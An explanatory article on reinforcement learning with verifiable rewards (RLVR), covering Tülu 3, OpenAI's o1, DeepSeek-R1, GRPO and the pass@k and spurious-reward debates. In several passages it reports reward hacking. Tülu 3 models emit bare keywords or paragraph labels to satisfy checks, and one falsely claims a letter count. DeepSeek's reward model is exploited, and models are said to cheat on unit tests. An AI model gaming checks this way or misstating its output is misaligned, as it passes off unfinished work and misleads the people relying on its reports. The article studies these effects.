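# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the rise of reasoning models

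## Tülu 3: where the name came from and how the method works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program (the verifier) marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. The method suits math problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, named the method in November 2024 in its technical report on the Tülu 3 family of models. Within a few months, RLVR had become central to training reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

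Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Given a maths problem, it may write another maths problem instead of solving the first. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Many of those answers contain a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Models tend to do better on problems with several steps when they write a chain of thought than when they answer straight away. Developers train a reasoning model, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

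Imitation is limited because often nobody can write down the ideal answer, though most people can pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the need for this method with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring a reply means judging its clarity, accuracy and completeness without a definitive answer to compare it with. But a reward model only estimates human preferences, and a language model trained against it for long enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a deduction from the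 reward that grows as the language model's outputs drift from those of the original model.

Lambert pairs the economics example with a question that doesn't need a reward model: what is the sum of all primes below 20? The answer is 77, and a few lines of code can check whether a reply ends in 77.

### From reward model to verifier

Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a project to publish a complete modern post-training recipe when commercial laboratories kept most of theirs private. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and later at 405 billion, and released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. After assembling the prompts, they trained each base model with supervised finetuning, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and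 finally with RLVR. *Tülu 3*, Lambert's post announcing the release, describes this last stage as RLHF with the reward model replaced by a scoring function that gives a positive reward if the answer is correct.

Formally, training looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts x and over answers y that π itself writes:

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

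Here v is the verifier's reward. Tülu 3 set it at 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a sound method with an error in the last line earns nothing. The reference model π_ref is the model at the start of the stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the trained model writes. The developers choose β, which sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from π_ref.

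Suppose the prompt is a grade-school word problem. A baker makes four trays of twelve rolls and sells 29 of them; how many are left? The model answers that four trays of twelve make 48 rolls, and 48 minus 29 leaves 19. The verifier compares only the final number with the answer stored in the dataset. They match, so v is 10. If β is 0.05 and the KL term for this answer is 20, the penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the answer earns 10 − 1 = 9. If the model had subtracted incorrectly and written 21, with the same KL term, it would have earned 0 − 1 = −1.

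In the team's published runs on single datasets, the KL divergence stayed at roughly 20 or below. With β at 0.05, the penalty would cancel the whole reward only at a KL of 200. For a single answer, a KL of 20 means that the trained model is e^20 times, or nearly 500 million times, more likely than the starting model to write exactly that text. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.2 per token.

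Tülu 3 then used the reward to update the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm already familiar from RLHF. PPO compares the reward with a forecast from another network, the value model. It raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the reward is higher than the forecast and lowers it if the reward is lower. It also limits how much any one update can change those probabilities. If the forecast for the baker's problem was 6, a reward of 9 makes the model more likely to produce that working next time.

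The verifier checks only the final number, but the update applies to the whole answer, including the chain of thought, so two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out get the same 9 as a clean derivation. The method relies on good working leading to right answers more often than bad working does, over many attempts. Supervised finetuning typically passes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR, as Lambert notes, can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few examples. Tülu 3 made fewer passes, with a run of 200,000 sampled answers on its grade-school maths set amounting to about 27 attempts per question.

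### What the verifiers checked

The team assembled three sets of prompts. The first contained 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, for which the verifier compared the final number with the stored one, as in the baker example. The second contained 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The verifier again extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference solution, but these answers could be fractions or algebraic expressions. The third contained 14,973 prompts that tested precise instruction following. Each added a checkable constraint to an ordinary request, such as using certain words or writing a set number of paragraphs, and the verifier checked whether the reply met it.

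This RLVR stage included no coding tasks, although code with tests later became a standard example of the method. According to the launch post, the stage covered only mathematics and following precise instructions, with code to come later.

The instruction-following verifier is much weaker than the other two. It checks whether a keyword is present, but not whether the reply answers the request. The team published replies from two runs to prompts that asked the model to measure the length of a pen in centimetres, each with a different constraint. In the run with β at 0.01, when the prompt required the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the entire reply was those two words. When the prompt required "craspedodromous" 25 times, the reply only repeated that word. In the run with β at 0.1, where the penalty for drifting was ten times as large, the model estimated the pen at 15 to 20 centimetres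 and used "timberlike" and "unconnectedly" in sentences about it.

The stronger penalty did not fully solve the problem. When asked for five paragraphs, both models wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on. When a prompt required the letter e fourteen times, the β = 0.1 model wrote a reply of sensible length and stated that the letter appeared 14 times, but it appeared fifteen times. A strict count would fail that reply, though most readers would prefer it to the row of e's from the other run. These are early, harmless examples of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

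In the team's experiments, models that drifted far from their starting point usually had lower average scores on the full set of evaluations, which is a reason to keep β well above zero. Later practice favoured lower values for a time. In *Lecture 5* of his 2026 course, Lambert reports that RLVR on single-turn maths problems usually sets β to zero, on the grounds that verifiable rewards resist over-optimization. He adds that a KL term is now returning in long training runs for agents, where it helps stability. The pen replies suggest that resistance to over-optimization is a property of mathematics more than of verifiable rewards in general, because a model can seldom reach the right final number without solving the problem but can produce a keyword without doing anything else.

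The team found that adding a reward model's score to the verifier's, which might have restored some common sense, made the results noisier.

### What the stage added in 2024

RLVR played only a small part in the results the first time it was used. From the 405-billion-parameter model's preference-trained checkpoint to its RLVR checkpoint, the average over all benchmarks other than safety rose from 79.0 to 80.0. Accuracy rose from 59.9 to 67.3 per cent on the MATH benchmark and from 94.2 to 95.5 on GSM8K. The score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

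The 1.3-point fall in HumanEval deserves little weight, because the benchmark has 164 problems and the fall amounts to about two of them. The score did not change at the two smaller model sizes. These figures give no evidence that training on mathematics improves coding.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that at this size the team trained on MATH prompts alone, because this worked better than the mixture that suited the smaller models. The gain on GSM8K and the one-point gain on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval therefore came without RLVR training on either kind of task, so a little of the improvement carried over. The run used 256 GPUs, and each round took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to copy the updated weights across and 1,500 to train. MATH scores had not levelled off when the team ran out of computing time, and the released model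 is the last checkpoint saved.

Ai2 also observed that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405 billion parameters (7.4 points) than at 70 billion (0.7) or 8 billion (1.7), but the scores from the earlier stages make these gains harder to compare.

| Model size (parameters) | MATH after supervised finetuning | MATH after preference tuning | MATH after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
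| 70 billion | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405 billion | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

Preference tuning had already raised the MATH score by about ten points at the two smaller sizes, but had lowered it by 3.5 points at the largest. Nearly half of the 405-billion-parameter model's gain from RLVR therefore reversed that drop, and its net gain over supervised finetuning was 3.9 points. The training data also differed. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from these other differences, and the smallest model gained more from RLVR than the middle one.

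The launch post calls RLVR the most exciting part of the release, on the grounds that it improves average performance instead of raising one score while lowering others. The averages support this only weakly, since the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 64.7 to 65.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 76.2. Preference tuning had added roughly four points at each size.

Tülu 3's RLVR stage did not produce a reasoning model. In the team's GSM8K runs, answers stayed at around 80 to 130 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a harder problem. OpenAI's o1, released two months before the term RLVR was introduced, already wrote these longer responses.

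### An old idea under a new name

The Tülu 3 team described RLVR as a simplified form of two existing approaches: improving a model's reasoning with its own successful attempts, and reinforcement learning from code execution. Lambert goes further and calls learning from whether an answer is correct almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

Lambert traces the method back to STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", from 2022. STaR has a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, finetunes the model on it, and repeats. Lambert regards this as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a different way of filtering the samples. Its successor, Quiet-STaR, had the model generate tokens of thought before attempting an answer and based the reward on how probable those thoughts made the correct text, so the reward was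 graded rather than all or nothing like Tülu 3's. TRICE, from 2023, also trained on reasoning traces with known answers, using its own statistical procedure. VinePPO, from 2024, is the closest to Tülu 3. It used a PPO-based algorithm with a binary reward for correctness and trained on GSM8K and MATH, the same two sources of maths problems that Tülu 3 would use. Other groups had meanwhile based rewards on running code or checking formal proofs.

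Given VinePPO, it is hard to name any original component of the RLVR stage. Lambert's case for the work is that Tülu 3 placed this kind of training at the end of a general recipe, on a model that had already been through preference tuning, while checking a broad set of evaluations for damage. Earlier methods had either stayed small or produced models that gave up general ability for better mathematics or code. The scores above are better evidence that the stage did little damage than that it brought a large benefit.

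Commercial laboratories may have used the method even earlier. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), Lambert recalls a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the inventors of PPO. Schulman confirmed several of Lambert's guesses about post-training in industry and remarked that "everyone just does RL on outputs". Lambert says the team got the idea from that remark and set out to scale it into a general method. This is Lambert's memory of a private conversation, and it is unclear what "everyone" was doing or on which tasks, but it suggests that Ai2 named a practice that others had kept quiet about. Lambert credits most of the technical work to Costa Huang, then Ai2's lead reinforcement learning engineer, and Hamish Ivison, a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

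The team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, or RLGT. Lambert explains in both the book and the interview that this name was too narrow, because a ground truth is a single correct answer and few subjects besides mathematics have one. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and many replies can satisfy an instruction to write five paragraphs. "Verifiable" covers these tasks as well as maths problems, since a function can check the result in each case. The team chose the broader term before it had trained on any code.

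The team also wanted RLHF's successor to have a matching four-letter name. "It's not that much magic to it," Lambert told Latent Space, though he called the choice deliberate. He dates the name's wide adoption to the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and says he considered the name settled once Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had started using it.

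## o1 and DeepSeek-R1: how RLVR became central to reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits the model's results to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI says o1 learned during training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one was failing.

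The main evidence came from the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad with fifteen questions whose answers are all whole numbers. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12 per cent of the problems. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also published two charts, which showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking about each question. Both charts put computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required a larger increase in computing power than the last.

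OpenAI did not disclose how it scored the answers, which algorithm it used, or which problems it trained on. It showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage and partly because it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI argued that monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so the company could not train the chain of thought to follow policy or please users.

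Calling o1 an RLVR model is therefore partly an inference. Test results support it, since human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some tasks that were mainly about language. However, OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rank the 1,000 attempts, and it may have trained with learned graders too. In his December 2024 talk *The State of Reasoning*, Lambert said that he had added the word "verifiable" to OpenAI's description. In his slides, he described his belief about o1 as "a lot of RL on verifiable outcomes".

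Outsiders also disagreed about whether o1 ran an explicit search over possible solutions when it answered. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that it just wrote one long chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer* takes the similar view that the model learned to search within its own text, but says that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked.

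### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights and a technical report. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the next day, called R1 a true replication of o1 and noted that research on reasoning models had lacked a clear founding paper until then.

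In the central experiment of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model, R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised finetuning first. They suspected that imitating human solutions would limit the model, because people often leave out the checking and false starts when they write solutions down.

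The team used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference or, for programs, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside the tags. The team did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit one during large-scale training.

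DeepSeek chose problems whose answers its verifiers could check. The reasoning data included about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

### How GRPO turns marks into updates

Tülu 3 had used PPO, which needs a value model to predict the reward. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and predicting the reward gets harder as chains of thought get longer, since the language model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in 2024. GRPO drops the value model and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

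For a question q, the model writes a group of G answers, and the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The format reward makes no difference when all eight answers earn it, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

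If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, which is one reason the method needs a strong base model.

The advantages enter an objective that training tries to make as large as possible, averaged over questions and over the answers in each group:

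min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely does not increase the objective further. The last term is the KL penalty also used in Tülu 3. DeepSeek kept both limits loose. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, it set ε to 10, which lets a correct answer become eleven times as likely before the clip applies. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its original starting point.

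GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. When the DeepSeek team compared them on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training, with one attempt per problem. A majority vote over several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7 per cent. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Tülu 3's runs were much smaller. According to Lambert, they usually lasted hundreds of steps, but only about 50 for the largest model.

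The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the final score as 71.0 per cent. The higher figure appears in the revised paper and in Nature Asia's summary of the version that *Nature* published in September 2025. The difference is about one question on a fifteen-question exam.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither reward depended on length. This was probably because answers with more working and checking were right more often, so training reinforced them. The length limit mattered too, as both accuracy and average length jumped when the team raised it from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200.

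The team also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer responses alone would raise this count, so it is weak evidence that the model reflected more per page. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one transcript the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts again. The team presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce strategies nobody taught. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training data included a lot of mathematical and programming text with reasoning in it, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have selected habits that were already there.

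R1-Zero was unsuitable as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought, and it gave users only the final answer, without explanation. It also did poorly at general writing and following instructions.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero in four stages. First, it finetuned the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. Most of these began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a readable, conversational style. Second, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, adding a reward that increased with the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

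In the third stage, the team sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones. They then went back to the base model and finetuned it on about 600,000 of these answers plus 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which combined verifiers for reasoning problems with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

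| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after cold-start finetuning | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second finetuning | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Codeforces is a competitive programming site with chess-style ratings, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two replies is better. The cold-start model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on the AIME. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score the most, but because a model judges the replies, this gain may not reflect what people want.

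Making R1 more readable than R1-Zero lowered its scores on some tests. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on problems from a 2024 Chinese olympiad, while the final R1 scored 78.8. R1-Zero also did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and DeepSeek deliberately shifted R1's style towards "I" because users found it more engaging. The team warned that this could lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that its vivid reasoning mainly reflected DeepSeek's engineering.

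R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1. It scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 for o1, and had a Codeforces rating of 2029, compared with 2061. It was also much cheaper to use, with Interconnects listing its price at $2.19 per million output tokens and o1's at $60. R1's answers could also be used to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them did better than one of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

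Reviewers' comments at *Nature* led the DeepSeek team to tone down human-like descriptions of the model and add information about data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a *Nature* news report. The supplementary material put the training cost at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 covers the main training runs and data creation at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, but not the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

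OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be certain of this but thought other labs' replications showed that the training method worked without such copying. R1's success shows that simple rewards for correct answers were enough to reach o1's level, but it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1.

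### How the name spread

DeepSeek wrote of "rule-based" rewards and "pure" reinforcement learning. The day after R1's release, Lambert wrote that its accuracy rewards belonged to the domains he had been calling verifiable, and he mentioned a forthcoming larger application of "Tülu 3 RLVR". By 4 June 2025 he was using "RLVR" for the whole field. Interconnects' *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models* (2025) attributes the excitement over reasoning models to the discovery that scaling RLVR teaches useful skills, and identifies R1 as the first public confirmation.

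People at other laboratories were using the term by then, though not quite as a fixed phrase. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, called the approach "RL from Verifiable Rewards, or something like this". A year later Patel used "RLVR" in an essay without spelling it out.

### Douglas's feedback-loop account

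Douglas told Patel that the biggest change of the previous year was that reinforcement learning in language models had finally worked. He said it could produce expert-level reliability given the right feedback loop, though he thought this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Human preferences are a poor signal because people misjudge answers, for example by favouring long ones. A correct maths answer or a passed unit test is a much cleaner signal, though he noted that models can sometimes cheat on tests.

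This explains why software came early, because code either compiles or doesn't and tests can run automatically, while essays have no equivalent check. Douglas thought AI was more likely to do Nobel Prize-winning work than to write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that can be checked along the way. He also pointed out that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn, which is why the eight failed answers were a problem. Language models have an advantage over older game-playing systems here, since pretraining already lets them solve some of the basic tasks.

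Douglas forecast that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. These are rather different standards. In June 2026, Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* described models solving more ambitious problems over longer spans, which he thought was obvious to anyone who coded with them. This is consistent with Douglas's forecast, but the essay gives no task lengths to show which standard the agents met.

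Computer use is a more awkward case for Douglas, because it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax form. In 2025 Douglas admitted he had expected agents to be a little better at using computers, but he considered the shortfall temporary. A year later, Patel wrote that progress was still slow. Patel's explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same code, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page without Amazon blocking them. Developers can build replicas of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel allows for other causes, such as the smaller amount of good visual data in pretraining.

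His point fits GRPO, which trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same question. Nobody can rerun a court case or a new business sixteen times to see which attempt went best. Douglas's good feedback loop therefore has to be easy to repeat, and many valuable tasks are not, even when their outcomes are clear.

### Mixing verifiers with other graders

R1's training combined verifiers with judgments from other models. Its final stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training against the helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking. To build that reward model, DeepSeek had a language model compare pairs of replies. The judge first wrote its own answer, then assessed each reply for qualities such as relevance and concision. The team ran every comparison four times with the order of the replies shuffled and kept only pairs with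 a clear difference. For some reasoning problems that simple rules couldn't grade, a judge model checked whether the new answer agreed with a reference answer.

Developers have since extended this kind of grading with rubrics, lists of specific things a good answer should do. A judge model marks each item separately, and the marks add up to a reward. This lets developers use reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing reports or giving medical advice, but the reward again depends on a model's judgement. Lambert notes that developers still use large amounts of preference training (RLHF) on models trained with a large amount of RLVR.

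Tools widen the range of tasks further. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1 to train Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on tasks requiring a browser and Python. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests that such training makes a model more reliable at the individual steps, while prompting and longer running times produce the full report. A program can check whether the agent found a particular fact, but the quality of the whole report, Lambert argues, is much closer to a matter of human preference.

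## The pass@k experiments: does RLVR teach anything new?

RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training, and researchers disagree about how much this limits what the model can learn. Training may only make the base model produce its existing solutions more often, or it may build on them until the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Either effect could raise a benchmark score, because a model that goes from solving a problem in one of ten attempts to nine of ten may only have become more consistent.

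To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, 10 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is then 10 per cent, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9^64, or about 99.9 per cent. After RLVR, the model solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems has risen to 45 per cent, but its average pass@64 has fallen to about 50 per cent because it can solve only A. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can run 64 attempts and check them all.

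The exact value of p is unknown, so researchers sample n ≥ k answers and count the number that are correct, c. They then estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-answer subsets of the sample that include at least one correct answer.

### Base models catch up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities used this measure to challenge the idea that RLVR adds new abilities. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, along with RLVR-trained versions that other groups had released. They sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and ran similar tests on programming and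 on maths problems with images.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others.

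| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. When the team compared six training algorithms, models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these test problems, and models trained with all six did so on MATH500. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that RLVR failed to widen the range of problems the models could solve than that it must narrow that range.

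AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with 1,024 attempts may guess the right one by luck. To check for this, the team read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The coding results followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full set of tests are hard to produce by luck.

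The base 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On two AIME problems, the team also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and they looked like answers the base model already tended to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers outperformed its base model at every k they tested, since a stronger teacher can supply solutions that the student would not find.

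On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue's team says it is not claiming that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and accepts that larger models and more data might change the result. The team adds that training may come across a solution the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts, but almost certainly won't come across one it finds once in ten billion. Developers of another model, AceReason-Nemotron, had reported four AIME problems that it solved and its starting model did not in 64 attempts. When Yue's team kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

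### Rewards with no information in them

Two months later, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a study co-written by Lambert, gave more reason to think that RLVR brings out abilities a model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced GRPO, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that gave little or no information about whether an answer was right. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark.

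| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50 per cent chance of reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something the model could already do. The team found one candidate in the model's habit of writing Python while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, around 90 per cent or more of its answers contained Python. This increase explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen 11.5 points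 to 60.9.

In a version revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip. Random rewards should make each behaviour less likely as often as more likely, but the clip limits how far a token's probability can move in proportion to its previous value. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before the clip applies, while a token at 90 per cent never reaches its upper limit, which would be 108 per cent. Common behaviours can therefore become more common at the expense of rare ones, even when rewards are random.

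Meta's Llama and Ai2's OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. *Spurious Rewards* also tested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that uses the model's own majority answers as labels. Both worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on the others.

Another proposed explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and argued that Qwen had probably seen the benchmark during pretraining. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also cites findings that the clip's effect was too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family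 improved too. It treats the cause as unsettled.

Whichever explanation is right, a new reward that raises a Qwen model's score on an old maths benchmark may be no better than a random one. Researchers need to compare it with a random reward, try it on other model families and use problems written after the model's pretraining. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after pretraining, correct rewards had a clear advantage over spurious ones, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. The same caution applies to both sides of the dispute over new abilities, because most of their experiments also used Qwen models.

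### Counting only sound reasoning

In the ICLR paper *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k overstates base models' mathematical ability. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 maths problems. Another language model checked each chain several times, and the team reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining its verdicts.

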